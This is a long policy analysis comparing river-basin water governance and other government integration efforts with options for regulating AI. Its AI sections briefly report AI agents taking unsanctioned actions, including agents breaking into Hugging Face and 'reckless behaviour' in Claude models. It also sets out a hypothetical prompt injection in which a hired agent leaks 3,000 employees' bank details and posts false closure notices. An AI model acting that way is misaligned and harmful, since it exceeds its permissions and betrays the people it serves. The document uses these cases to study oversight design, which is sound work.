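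1. They listed every national policy instrument for managing flood risk, such as a ban on clearing forests or a duty to draw hazard maps. They found 89 of them in 29 laws and ordinances. Lawmakers had since abolished 27.
2. They identified 11 issues related to floods and checked every article of the 29 texts to see which issues it regulated.
3. They recorded a link between two laws each time both regulated the same issue. They used the number of links as a measure of the room for conflict.

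| Year | Policies in force | Links between laws | Links per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990 | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2000 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 2010 | 57 | 174 | 3.05 |

The researchers call the entries in the second column legal documents. They are probably instruments, since there were only 29 laws and ordinances.

The researchers divide the history into three phases. From 1848 to 1874, the government had few flood policies. From 1874 to 1991, lawmakers added 33 instruments and dropped three. For most of that time each law regulated its own issues, and the first links appeared only after the Spatial Planning Act of 1979. Since about 1991, links have grown faster than policies, which the researchers interpret as the complexity trap. The share of instruments that lawmakers had abolished rose from 8% in 1990 to 30% in 2015, but the researchers conclude that new links outpaced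 the repeals.

In 2011 Switzerland revised its water protection law to return rivers to a more natural state. This helps wildlife and gives floods more room, but it also limits hydropower, which the country needs as it gives up nuclear energy. Officials planning a flood project have to weigh these aims, and long negotiations can delay or stop the project. The laws seldom specify how the aims fit together. The nine main legal texts could refer to one another in 72 ways, but only five such references concern floods. The Hydraulic Engineering Act is a useful exception, since it requires officials to try river maintenance and land-use planning first and allows them to build flood defences only if those are not enough.

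This is good evidence that officials have more to coordinate than they did in 1990. It is much weaker evidence that coherence has fallen, because the researchers measured coherence by counting links between laws that regulate the same issue. Three laws on hazard maps form three links, four form six, and five form ten. Links therefore grow faster than laws whenever new laws cover issues that are already regulated, even if the laws agree perfectly. The researchers did not check whether linked laws contradict or support each other, though they think it plausible that most growth in links brings incoherence.

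Their coherence score has a similar weakness. It is the share of instruments that lawmakers have abolished, minus the number of links per policy. The share can't exceed 1, but the number of links per policy has no upper limit and had already passed 3 by 2010, so no amount of repeal could have offset it. The researchers also didn't observe integration itself. They simulated it with a formula that assumes an S-shaped curve, so 1991 marks when links began to multiply, which may not be when flood policy began to work less well.

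The study also covers only one field in one country. The researchers see no reason why Switzerland would be unusually prone to the trap, since it has no more barriers to coordination than other Western democracies. Flood policy may be unusual, though, because disasters keep prompting new laws.

### More policies, and no less damage

A related study, *Integrated Water Resources Management and Policy Integration* (Metz and Glaus, 2019), counted 92 Swiss flood instruments over the same period and compared their growth with flood damage. Floods and related disasters such as landslides cost €7.1 billion between 1972 and 2007, adjusted for inflation. The worst year was 2005, at more than €1.8 billion. Damage was above average in two years of the 1970s and in four years between 2000 and 2007.

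This does not mean that the policies failed. Damage also depends on the weather and on how much people have built beside rivers, and it might have been greater without the policies. Disasters also lead to new laws, so damage and the number of laws could rise together even if every law helped. Metz and Glaus acknowledge this and did not test how the policies affected flood risk. Their damage figures also end ten years before their count of policies does.

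Their survey points to another possible problem, weak enforcement. They asked 146 flood experts on the Aare, Thur and Kander rivers what makes a good policy. On all three rivers, the experts favoured integration with other policies, strong pressure on the people whose behaviour has to change, penalties for breaking the rules, and public funding. Most Swiss instruments are compulsory, but few carry serious penalties, and people had built in flood hazard zones without being punished. A government with that problem needs inspectors and fines at least as much as coherent laws.

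### Layering

Governments often create a new agency without abolishing the old one, because the old one has staff, a budget and supporters. Political scientists call this layering. Policies also tend to last. Metz and Glaus found that 65 of the 92 flood instruments they studied were still in force. Meijerink and Huitema had already found the same pattern in river basin organisations.

A coordinating body simplifies matters only if ministries work through it. Six ministries that all deal directly with each other have 15 relationships. Working only through a coordinating body reduces these to six, but if the ministries also keep dealing directly with each other, there are 21.

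*Enablers and Obstacles in Integrated Water Resources Management (IWRM) Implementation* (2026), a review of 375 studies, reports that six ministries share responsibility for water in Mongolia. The government added basin agencies, but they had vague mandates and no effective power to decide. In the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, the state set up formal associations of water users, which lacked legitimacy and the means to operate. Farmers already had informal associations that got results, but the two kinds had no connection with each other. The Fergana case is the clearer example of new fragmentation because the reform produced two systems for one job, while the division among Mongolia's ministries existed regardless of the reform.

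We can't tell from these cases how common layering is, because the reviewers chose them partly for being often cited by other researchers and partly to illustrate each kind of obstacle.

Keeping the old institutions for a while can also be sensible. When Afghanistan's imported arrangement for managing river basins failed in a drought, people relied partly on customary rules that the reformers had largely ignored. Keeping both old and new institutions does damage when nobody decides whose decisions prevail or when the old body should hand over its work.

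### Boundaries that move

A river basin authority brings together upstream and downstream users who used to answer to different governments. But those governments usually keep control of farming, energy and land planning, so the reform can separate water management from control of the activities that affect water most.

Suppose a river runs through three provinces, and each province manages its own water, farming, energy and land planning. A basin authority then takes over water in all three.

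| Relationship | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Water in one province with water in another (3 pairs) | Between governments | Inside one authority |
| Water with farming, energy or planning in the same province (9 pairs) | Inside one government | Between organisations |

The reform unites three relationships and splits nine. If all nine worked well before, the reform is worthwhile only if each of the three is worth more than three times as much as each of the nine. That may well be true where upstream farms leave too little water for cities downstream. The example probably overstates the loss, because departments of the same government often fail to coordinate. In Andalusia, cuts in water rights stalled even though one regional government was responsible for both the river basin plan and farm policy.

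Burkina Faso passed a water law in line with IWRM, but officials responsible for water, health, farming and the environment barely communicated, according to *Enablers and Obstacles*. In Ethiopia's Awash basin, water policy and economic priorities remained misaligned. In both cases, sectors stayed apart after a reform, but it is unclear whether the new boundary caused this.

The evidence from South Africa is more direct. *Emergence, interpretations and translations of IWRM in South Africa* (Movik, Mehta and van Koppen, 2016) found that the effort to align institutions with river basins became a long power struggle between supporters of central control and supporters of local control. Mehta, Movik and colleagues report in *Flows and Practices*, a wider set of studies from southern Africa, that the new arrangements tended to concentrate control over water among the state and powerful users.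 They also think IWRM may have focused policy on managing water when many poor people still lacked access to it.

No boundary can include everything that matters. *Finding practical approaches to IWRM* (Butterworth, Warner and colleagues, 2010) describes integration between groundwater and surface water, between sectors, along the chain from drinking water to sewage treatment, and across administrative borders. An aquifer, a sewer network and a farming region rarely cover the same area. Even a body with a wide remit may exclude some interests. *Enablers and Obstacles* cites Israel, where farming interests captured a technically integrated system and excluded urban and environmental groups.

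Officials can repair some of the broken links without redrawing the boundary again. Basin plans often have no statutory force, so local planners can ignore them. Writing the basin's goals into official land-use plans would give them more weight.

### Integration in name only

A government can also pass an IWRM law, set up a council and leave the real decisions with whoever made them before. Biswas (2008) thought this was close to the normal result, and doubted that an objective analyst could give any activity in the world even 30 on a scale from 1 (no integration) to 100 (full integration). Governments have since given themselves higher scores in the UN survey, but the survey mostly tracks laws and institutions, while Biswas's 30 is one critic's judgement.

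IWRM's vagueness makes this kind of adoption easy. In an earlier article, Biswas complained that nobody agreed on what to integrate, how to do it or who should be responsible. Molle called IWRM a "nirvana concept", which helps explain why this disagreement didn't slow its spread, because a ministry risks little by endorsing an ideal that commits it to nothing.

Dependence on donor money can also cause fragmentation. Burkina Faso adopted IWRM early and international organisations held it up as a model, but *Enablers and Obstacles* describes its reform as entirely dependent on outside support. Local institutions had no budget of their own, and public participation was symbolic. A country in this position can end up describing one water system in its reports to donors while another allocates the water. If the donors leave, the new body keeps a mandate it can't carry out, while older agencies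 can say the work is no longer theirs.

Giordano and Shah (2014), in *From IWRM back to integrated water resources management*, distinguish the ordinary idea of managing water as a whole from IWRM, a package of principles that donors fund and promote. They argue that the package has become an end in itself, and that it has sometimes undermined working systems, delayed needed reforms and served as cover for other agendas.

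One example is groundwater in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavy subsidies made electricity so cheap for farmers that they pumped too much. The subsidies also nearly bankrupted the power industry, and villages had a poor electricity supply. According to IWMI, the International Water Management Institute, the standard IWRM answer was to charge the full cost of electricity and water. Giordano called that politically impossible, because it could set off mass protests and bring down a government. The institute proposed keeping a better-designed subsidy and supplying farms through separate power lines, which let a power company limit pumping hours without cutting off homes.

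The institute was describing its own proposal, so it isn't a neutral judge. The case is also weaker evidence against integration than Giordano and Shah's argument might suggest. Using electricity policy to protect groundwater is integration in the ordinary sense, though without the rest of the package, such as full-cost pricing.

### What defenders say

Most defenders of the reforms accept that results have been disappointing and blame the way governments carried them out. *Rivers, Lakes, and Aquifers* (2026), a policy brief from the International Water Resources Association, describes basin-level integrated water resources management (IWRM) as widely recognised but unevenly implemented because of gaps in political commitment, money and institutional capacity. The brief summarises a special issue of the association's journal and doesn't necessarily represent the association's views.

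Other evidence supports part of this reply. Few of the 41 water cases succeeded without strong capacity, and lack of funding was the main obstacle to Europe's river basin plans.

Butterworth and colleagues sympathise with many critics of IWRM but want to make it more practical. They point out that governments have often carried it out in a way that suits only countries with the most developed water systems and management. This can be a criticism of the idea as well as of its execution, because if a reform needs skilled staff and reliable funding, and most countries adopting it have neither, its designers should have expected it to fail there.

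Integration is supposed to reconcile conflicting interests, so its supporters can't excuse its failures by blaming weak political commitment. The IWRA brief reports that integration in the Mekong region has weakened as Laos builds hydropower dams despite its neighbours' concerns. A better-funded basin organisation would not change Laos's interest in selling or using the electricity. According to Batchelor and Butterworth (2014), some critics similarly say that IWRM takes too little account of politics. The IWRA brief also gives a more encouraging example, in which Kenya and Uganda built up cooperation by discussing in a joint working group how to share the benefits of their waters.

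The World Water Council's *Revitalising IWRM for the 2030 Agenda* is more optimistic about conflict. It cites a UN analysis which found that, of the 169 targets in the Sustainable Development Goals, 59 support the water targets and 13 may conflict with them. If that is right, agencies should often benefit from cooperating. But the count gives every target the same weight, and a few conflicts over food or energy could outweigh many small gains.

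Other defenders blame the version of IWRM that donors promoted. They argue that the 1992 Rio summit endorsed both water management and water development, but that the Dublin principles later displaced the development part. On this account, the Dublin approach discouraged poor countries from building dams, canals and other works they needed, while countries that kept to the Rio version made more progress. The argument rests on a review of case studies, so it is hard to rule out that the more successful countries were richer or better governed.

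### The problem with the list of obstacles

*Enablers and Obstacles* reviews the literature to identify what helps and hinders IWRM. It searched for English-language journal articles in May 2023, found 1,093 records and kept 375 that evaluated IWRM in a particular place. For each article, it recorded the three most prominent factors that had helped and the three that had hindered.

| Most common obstacles | Share of studies | Most common helping factors | Share of studies |
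|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented, overlapping or weak institutions | 46% | Stronger institutions | 55% |
| Poor coordination, communication and participation | 36% | Wider participation | 47% |
| Lack of money and dependence on donors | 29% | New technology and modelling | 31% |

The first two obstacles are much the same as the problem IWRM is meant to solve. If fragmentation prevents the reform from working, the reform will work best where it is least needed. The main factor that helps is stronger institutions, but the review's definition of these includes coordination across sectors and levels of government, so that finding is largely circular too.

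This doesn't prove IWRM is useless. A reform can reduce fragmentation gradually and still meet resistance from the agencies it tries to bring together. The review doesn't separate fragmentation that existed before a reform from fragmentation that grew afterwards, so it can't show whether this happened. It also puts fragmentation and weak institutions in one category, although they need different remedies. A government can join up competent agencies, but joining up weak ones may only produce one larger agency that is still weak.

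The percentages show how often researchers mentioned a factor, not how much it mattered. The same case can also count on both sides. The reviewers cite one study of Mongolia as evidence that basin councils improved water governance, and cite it again, along with a second study, as evidence that governance there is fragile. Both findings may be true, for different bodies or periods, but a percentage can't show that.

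### Telling a bad idea from bad execution

Critics and defenders expect different results from the same comparisons, so better evidence could settle part of the dispute.

| Comparison | If the idea is sound but governments carry it out badly | If the idea is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Places with equal money and skills, with and without integration | Integrated places do better | Integrated places do no better |
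| A weak basin body before and after it gets more money | Results improve more than if separate agencies had received the money | Results improve no more than that |
| Reforms at different stages of completion | More complete reforms leave fewer conflicts unresolved | More complete reforms leave as many or more |

The first comparison is the most useful because it separates integration from capacity. In a rough version using the 41 water cases, those with strong capacity succeeded more often when they also had strong coordination. That favours the defenders, but a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in four even if coordination made no difference.

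Studies of policy integration outside water don't add much. Candel (2017) counted 1,278 studies, but only 18 assessed the effect on results, and two of those found a substantial benefit.

Researchers could test the complexity trap more easily by reading the laws that share an issue and sorting the 174 Swiss links by whether the laws support each other, contradict each other or do neither. If most of the links were harmless, the rise since 1990 would be weak evidence of a trap. If many were contradictory, researchers could check whether projects governed by those laws took longer or ended in court more often.

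Before a reform such as a new basin authority begins, researchers could also ask its backers to state what budget, staff and legal powers it needs for a fair trial, and what results they would expect after ten years if it had them. If the backers wait until it has failed, they will always be able to point to something it lacked.

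## How much of the water evidence applies to AI?

Nobody has tested the river basin findings on AI agencies, so applying them is a matter of judgement. Some differences between water and AI weaken a finding, and others strengthen it. Reforms in other fields also help, because if they ran into the same problems as the water reforms, the cause is probably the way governments work, and AI agencies should expect those problems too.

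### What would count as the basin?

AI has three rough substitutes for a river basin, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What an authority could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How a company trains, tests and protects all its models | What customers do with the models, and copies of published weights |
| Model | The same error in a bank, a hospital and a job centre | Flaws in the company's other models, and changes after the check |
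| Computing centre | A building with an owner, an address and a power supply | What customers' programs do there, and models that move elsewhere |

For frontier AI, the developer seems the best unit to oversee. Anthropic found reckless behaviour in several Claude models, and an authority that examined one model at a time could have missed the pattern. The EU and California already take this approach in part, since both use computing power to decide which models to cover and then place the duties on the developer. Computing centres are more like dams because they stay in one place, but a company can spread one training run over several centres and run the finished model in others.

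AI has no physical basin, but this matters less than it might seem. Meijerink and Huitema found that governments often drew basin boundaries partly for political or financial reasons, and that the serious disputes were about powers. An authority for AI developers could deal with testing, cybersecurity and misuse together, but hiring and medicine would stay outside its remit, just as farming and energy policy usually fall outside a basin authority's.

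### A few pipes and thousands of wells

Thousands of farmers may pump from one aquifer, but only about five laboratories develop frontier AI. The laboratories' customers are as scattered as the farmers, so AI combines two kinds of water problem, one with few actors to oversee and one with many.

In the 41 water cases, strong capacity seemed to help more with pollution, much of which comes from a few pipes, than with groundwater, which has many separate users. If frontier developers are like the pipes, a well-staffed regulator could oversee them without an elaborate organisation. The businesses that use their models are more like well owners, and agencies probably have to reach them sector by sector. The analogy is loose and rests on few cases, but it suggests that the need for integration may differ between the two groups.

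Having few developers makes oversight cheaper but also riskier. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that most expert testers work for private companies, so the regulator may know less than the firms it regulates. Mistakes also affect more people. If a basin authority wrongly refuses a farmer's licence, it harms one farm and perhaps a few neighbours. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, every user lost access to them for almost three weeks.

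### Six-year plans and thirty-day reviews

Europe's river basin plans run for six years. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. If five developers each released four major models a year, a six-year plan for AI would have to cover 120 releases, most of which nobody could have described when officials wrote the plan.

Reviewing the models individually would be more manageable. With twenty releases a year and thirty days of testing each, an average of about 1.6 models (20 × 30/365) would be under review at any moment. A permanent team could do that if it had enough skilled testers. A committee would find it harder, because one that met every three months would have a meeting during only about one in three of the thirty-day reviews. The pace of AI therefore favours permanent staff who can decide quickly, or rules that agencies agree on before a model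 arrives, over the slow consensus that many basin councils rely on.

Laws can also conflict because they run on different timescales, and the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) warns that assessing policies at a single moment hides these conflicts. The EU's main duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027. At the rate in the example, developers will release about 20 major models in the twelve months before then.

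AI changes quickly, which can make it easier to learn from a reform. Excess phosphorus can take decades to leave a lake, so a good water law may look like a failure for years. A rule that made chatbots safer could show results in the next generation of models, if someone was measuring the right outcomes.

### Measuring harm

Officials can measure the nutrients in a river and compare them with a limit. The Council on Foreign Relations says that AI benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer tells them apart. Test results also carry uncertainty that nobody reports. Harm to people is even harder to measure than what models can do. For example, there is no agreed way to count how often a chatbot has made someone's delusions worse.

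This makes some successful water arrangements hard to copy. Germany's Erftverband charges members roughly according to how much water they use or pollute, which gives a paper mill a reason to pollute less. An AI regulator could fund oversight by charging developers according to their revenue or computing power, but a developer that halved the harm its models did would still owe the same amount.

Poor measurement also makes any reform harder to judge. Even in water management, most published cases lacked detailed data on what happened to the water. An AI office could easily end up reporting how many meetings it held and how many agencies signed its strategy. Poor measurement affects separate agencies as well as integrated ones, so it is a reason to be less confident about both, not to prefer either.

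### What agencies can't tell each other

The Council on Foreign Relations points out that tests of frontier models would soon produce findings that are themselves national security assets, which examining stockbrokers has never done. A test that shows how to get a model to help with a cyberattack is also useful to attackers. Companies currently decide what access to give, usually one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

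Basin organisations are not always open either. Canada's Mackenzie board doesn't publish its meeting minutes, and Thailand's Ping committee has few duties to share information publicly. But their secrecy mostly keeps information from the public, while secrecy in AI may also keep it from other agencies. For example, a labour inspector without security clearance may not be allowed to read a test result that would explain a failure at work.

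The need for secrecy favours a lead authority over a wide forum, because fewer agencies would be informed. Yet a body with early access to every laboratory's models would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, according to three writers for the Council on Foreign Relations. They also worry that it could turn into an offshoot of the intelligence agencies, in which case health and labour officials would probably learn even less. An authority could pass on instructions without the evidence, such as telling hospitals not to use a model for calculating doses, but the hospitals would then have to trust a decision they couldn't check.

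### Candel's review

Governments have also tried to integrate environmental, food and transport policy. Candel (2017), in *Holy Grail or inflated expectations?*, reviewed research on integrated policy strategies, in which a whole government commits to dealing with a problem that crosses sectors. Of the 18 studies that assessed results, ten reported failure, six reported mixed results and two reported large success.

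Other researchers often cite the review for how few studies it found. Bolognesi, Metz and Nahrath (2021), in *Institutional complexity traps in policy integration processes*, write that Candel identified 1,278 studies of policy integration, only 18 of which assessed its effect on outcomes. This probably makes such assessments look rarer than they are, because 1,278 is more likely the number of search results. Candel searched two databases for phrases such as "integrated policy" and got many irrelevant publications. In a similar search, Trein, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on policy integration*, judged that 39% of 1,082 articles were empirical studies of the subject. If the same share applied to Candel's results, about 500 would have been relevant and 18 would be nearly 4% of them, not 1.4%, which still means that very few studies assessed outcomes.

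The two successes offer little help with AI. One comes from a review of programmes that combined nutrition with child development. It has the strongest evidence, because researchers in Colombia and Mozambique assigned children or communities to the programmes at random. But those programmes delivered two services to the same children, which is very different from getting two regulators to agree. The other is Swedish bioenergy policy, which the researcher judged successful because bioenergy production had doubled in two decades, though production might have grown for other reasons.

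Most of the strategies fell short because governments carried out only part of them. In the most extreme case, Britain never carried out its 1998 white paper on integrated transport, and later split the department responsible for both transport and the environment. In Australia, politicians agreed easily on an integrated oceans policy, then lost interest and went back to separate policies for each sector. These cases suggest that governments seldom complete integration, but they offer little evidence of what it achieves when they do.

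The obstacles also resemble those in water management. Candel lists turf wars between departments, vague goals, fading political support and too little money or staff, and notes that integrated strategies are supposed to overcome much the same problems. Binding measures seem to help. The European Commission's early programmes to recruit and promote women relied on encouragement and achieved little, while a later one with firmer requirements brought measurable improvement in most departments.

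Candel's evidence has serious weaknesses. Nine of the 18 studies have no methods section, and nearly all concern the environment, sustainable development or food. Candel also left out more modest reforms, such as regular exchanges of information, which may work better. So the review is a warning only about ambitious strategies.

### Newer research

Later research has not filled the gap. Trein and colleagues examined 413 empirical articles from 2010 to 2021. More than 82% relied on qualitative methods, about 85% studied a single country, and few mentioned policy evaluation. They counted phrases by computer, so they would have missed an article that measured results without using the term "policy evaluation". Even so, only 26 of the articles used regression analysis.

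Some recent findings are more favourable to integration. *National policy coherence counts for reducing inequality* (Browne, Dzebo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight countries and found that people thought most groups benefited when climate and development policies supported one another, and that vulnerable groups suffered most when policies conflicted. SEI, where several of these researchers work, says that coherence was six times more likely to be associated with benefits. But these are perceptions, and people who like a policy's results may be more inclined to call it coherent. *Does policy coherence make national implementation of global sustainability agendas more successful?* (Dzebo, Shawoo and Browne, 2025), a related review of earlier research, concludes that coherence is necessary but not sufficient.

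Coordination can also serve a bad aim efficiently. SEI's example is Operation Artemis in Colombia, a well-coordinated campaign against deforestation that used military force against Indigenous and rural communities in the Amazon. In AI, a security agency could similarly dominate a well-coordinated system and get other agencies to carry out its priorities.

The strongest new evidence is about cooperation between people who write policy and people who carry it out. Steinbacher (2025), in *Sustainable Policymaking*, followed environmental policy in 21 rich countries from 1980 to 2012. Countries that gave the officials who implement policy more say in its design had better environmental results. Following the same countries for decades is a better test than comparing them once, although other changes could still explain part of the link. If this also applies to AI, bank and hospital inspectors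 should help write the rules for AI in their sectors, whether or not the central regulators merge. The study doesn't show that finance and health officials would gain from working with one another.

In *Why perfect policy coherence is unattainable (and may be ill-advised)*, Cairney (2025) goes further and doubts that governments should try to remove fragmentation. Cairney reviewed 705 texts and found that supporters of coherence want incompatible things, such as firm direction from the centre and freedom for local officials. Separate agencies also let people develop expertise and build trust within a group of manageable size. The texts Cairney reviewed include those Trein and colleagues had collected, so the two reviews are not independent. Ling, Fahy and Dawney (2025) report in *Reframing the Evaluation of Integrated Care* that evaluations of integrated health care, in which hospitals and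 other services coordinate treatment, likewise often find patchy results.

### Britain merged its financial regulators and then split them

Finance resembles AI more than water does, because financial regulators oversee powerful companies with complicated products. Britain also tried something close to the single regulator that some people want for AI.

1. Several separate agencies supervised British finance until 1997, and the industry ran some of them. The government began merging them into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which gained its full powers in 2001.
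2. In 2007 Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, failed after customers rushed to withdraw their money. The FSA's chief executive admitted that it had not fully understood how tighter credit would affect the bank, according to Central Banking's *UK enters new regulatory landscape*.
3. In June 2010 the new chancellor, George Osborne, announced that the FSA would cease to exist in its current form (Central Banking's *Welcome to Twin Peaks*).
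4. In April 2013 two bodies replaced it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat customers.

The people in charge agreed that the FSA had failed. Turner (2013) wrote in the *Executive Chairman's Introduction* to the FSA's last annual report that the crisis had revealed significant deficiencies in the FSA's approach to prudential regulation, or keeping banks sound. Gordon Brown, who launched the FSA as chancellor, admitted in 2011 that there had been a "big mistake" in its design, according to the New Statesman's *Will the new regulators work?* (2013). Osborne also blamed the FSA for the crash, but as Brown's political opponent he had a reason to fault a body Brown had created.

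None of this proves that the merger caused the failure. The FSA may simply have been too big, which The Conversation's *After a long line of financial disasters, UK banks on regulatory change* treats as obvious. Another possible explanation is that one of its tasks distracted it from the other, but then it should have done one of them well. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance news site, reports that the FSA was blamed both for the banking crisis and for failing to stop firms from selling customers unsuitable products. Failing at both suggests a weakness in how it supervised firms, which a separate agency could have had too.

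One could even blame the failure on too little integration. The FSA supervised individual firms, but it shared responsibility for financial stability with the Bank of England and the Treasury, and all three had to act when Northern Rock got into trouble. Other countries' experience doesn't settle the matter. The crisis began in the United States, which had several separate bank regulators. The Netherlands already had the kind of split Britain later adopted, and it still had to rescue banks.

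The reform didn't return Britain to sectoral regulation either. Each new body covers several kinds of firm, and the bodies divide the work by purpose. Experts quoted by Carrier Management said that the real test would come in the next boom, when regulators would have to restrain firms that were making a lot of money. Gibson Dunn (2010), a law firm, also expected the change to impose a substantial cost on companies and the market. A government that merges its AI regulators and later reverses the merger would probably have to pay for both changes.

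### The Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans wanted agencies to share warnings and guard the borders together. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which combined all or part of 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The FBI and the CIA stayed outside, although the failure to share intelligence had been a central complaint.

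The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security on its high-risk list in 2003, and the department's management was still on the list ten years later. Congress did not merge the committees that oversaw the agencies, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that the department's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

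The clearest apparent failure was FEMA's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. Critics argued that the department had put terrorism ahead of natural disasters and taken away FEMA's independence. Congress seemed partly to agree, since in 2006 it gave FEMA more autonomy but kept it in the department. However, state and city officials also made serious mistakes, and few hurricanes had done so much damage. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, and then improved under new leadership. Its performance may therefore depend more on its leadership and staff than on its place in the government.

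It is just as hard to credit the merger with success. The United States has not had another attack on the scale of 2001, but the FBI, the intelligence agencies and airlines all changed their methods around the same time.

Candel (2019), in *The expediency of policy integration*, describes a problem that fits FEMA's case. Integrating work around one issue often loosens its connection with another and takes money and attention from elsewhere. Just as a department built around terrorism could neglect floods, an AI regulator built around cyberattacks could neglect harm to patients. Candel argues that full integration is feasible only if a government has both the capacity for it and leaders who keep pushing for it. Candel drew these conditions from a synthesis of earlier research and did not test them on new cases.

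### Which water findings transfer

| Finding | How well it transfers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating bodies without money or staff seldom achieve much | Well | It doesn't depend on rivers, and integrated strategies in other fields had the same problem |
| Governments add new bodies and keep most of the old ones | Well | Existing agencies have laws, staff and supporters in any field |
| Agencies can share information and still not act on it | Well | Officials in any field avoid imposing costs on the people they work with, as Spain's farm departments did |
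| Basins do better when several centres share power and coordinate | Weakly | The evidence is exploratory, and AI's secrecy and speed make coordination harder |
| A body can work well if members pay for what they use or pollute | Weakly | AI harm has no agreed measure, and a few developers would hold most of the votes |
| Added policies can create more conflicts than they resolve | Weakly | The Swiss researchers counted links between laws, not actual conflicts, and most AI laws are only a few years old |
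| The river basin is the right unit for management | Not at all | AI has no drainage area, and any unit would be a legal choice |
| Managers should work to a six-year plan | Not at all | Most of the models in use at the end would not exist when the plan began |
| Countries with more integrated management treat more of their waste water | Not at all | Money can buy a sewage works that is known to work, but AI harms have no equivalent |

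## Which arrangement suits which kind of linked AI risk?

The river basin findings that apply best to AI concern money, legal powers and what officials do with information. They don't support using one arrangement for every risk. AI risks affect one another in different ways, and a government could choose the lightest arrangement that deals with each kind of interaction. This approach is an untested inference from the water cases, the AI incidents of 2026 and the short record of a few coordinating bodies.

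### Four links, four arrangements

Officials should first check whether any agency has the power to act on the harm. If none does, only a legislature can provide it. If one does, the choice of arrangement depends on how the risks are linked.

| How the harms are linked | Arrangement the evidence favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw at a developer causes harm in several fields | Common rules for the few frontier developers, enforced by one body | One repair can remove the harm everywhere |
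| Harm in one field sets off harm in another | A shared incident channel, with a duty to act on reports | The best place to stop the chain may be in a field that suffers none of the later harm |
| A measure that helps one field hurts another | An accountable body that can settle the dispute | Agencies rarely accept a loss for another agency's benefit |
| The harms are separate | The existing agency for each field | Joint decisions would cost time and gain nothing |

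The shared channel would also serve cases in which one agency simply holds facts that another needs.

Common rules are most practical for frontier AI because only about five laboratories develop it. The EU has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If developers release twenty major models a year, the unit will have fewer than two people per model, even if it does nothing else.

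The AI Act also generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to press reports summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten test runs. Common rules that covered only released models would miss incidents like these.

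For cascades, a reporting channel is useful only if reports lead to action. Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions they found have both a deadline and a consequence. All four parts concern the organisation that reports, but Spanish water officials already had the reports they needed and did nothing with them. So a fifth part seems necessary, requiring the agency that receives a report to act within a set time or publish its reasons for not acting.

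The channel should probably accept reports of near misses too, since a cascade is easiest to stop before the first harm. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report them. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies come closest, because they call for a report when a serious incident may occur. Agencies would, however, have to sort through more false alarms.

The evidence on conflicting aims is weaker. Thailand's Ping committee achieved little without power over government departments, but Andalusia's government had power over both water and farming and still didn't cut water rights. A body that settles disputes therefore needs a deadline and a duty to publish its decision, as well as the power to decide, so that the public can blame it for not deciding.

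European data protection law already has something similar. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities have to cooperate on cross-border cases. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board can issue a binding decision. Direct conflicts between AI agencies still seem rare, so a narrow power to settle particular disputes would be easier to justify than a large new regulator.

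If a hospital sets up an AI scheduling tool badly and patients miss their appointments, the health regulator can deal with it alone. But sectoral agencies often lack money. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, and a parliamentary committee heard in February 2026 that lack of resources was the greatest hurdle to regulating it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Regulators have an interest in asking for more money, but if they are right, a new coordinating body funded from their budgets would make the shortage worse.

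### One incident under three arrangements

Suppose a haulage company uses an AI agent for personnel paperwork. A software firm built the agent on one of the leading models. One Friday night, the agent follows instructions hidden in a job application. It sends the bank details of 3,000 employees to an outside address, then posts notices to staff and on the company's public page that a depot will close on Monday.

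The company deletes the notices on Saturday but keeps the agent running, because the agent prepares next Friday's wages. The underlying weakness is in the model, and a hospital and a bank use agents built on the same model.

Four agencies have an interest in the case: the data protection authority, the labour inspectorate, the communications regulator and the cybersecurity agency.

| | Sectoral agencies alone | Sectoral agencies with a binding coordinator | Single AI regulator |
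|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the leak | The data protection authority, within 72 hours under a rule like the EU's | All four agencies, through one report | The regulator |
| Who learns of the false notices | Perhaps nobody officially | All four agencies | The regulator |
| Who connects the case with the hospital and the bank | Nobody has the task | The coordinator | The regulator, if its teams compare reports |
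| Who can halt the company's agent | The data protection authority | The same authority, by a deadline the coordinator sets | The regulator |
| Who can restrict the model | None of the four | The coordinator, if the law allows it | The regulator |
| Where the case is most likely to stall | After the first agency finishes its own part | While agencies agree on a response | In a queue behind larger threats |

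With sectoral agencies alone, the data protection authority can order the company to stop using the agent on personal data, which in practice shuts the agent down. That would stop the leak, but 3,000 people might not be paid on Friday. The labour inspectorate would want the agent to keep running until payday, and nobody can weigh the two claims against each other. The hospital and the bank would keep using agents with the same weakness.

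A coordinator could let the agent prepare the wages offline and then require it to stop. It could also warn the hospital and the bank. But if it only has the power to call meetings, the case will probably end much as it would have without a coordinator.

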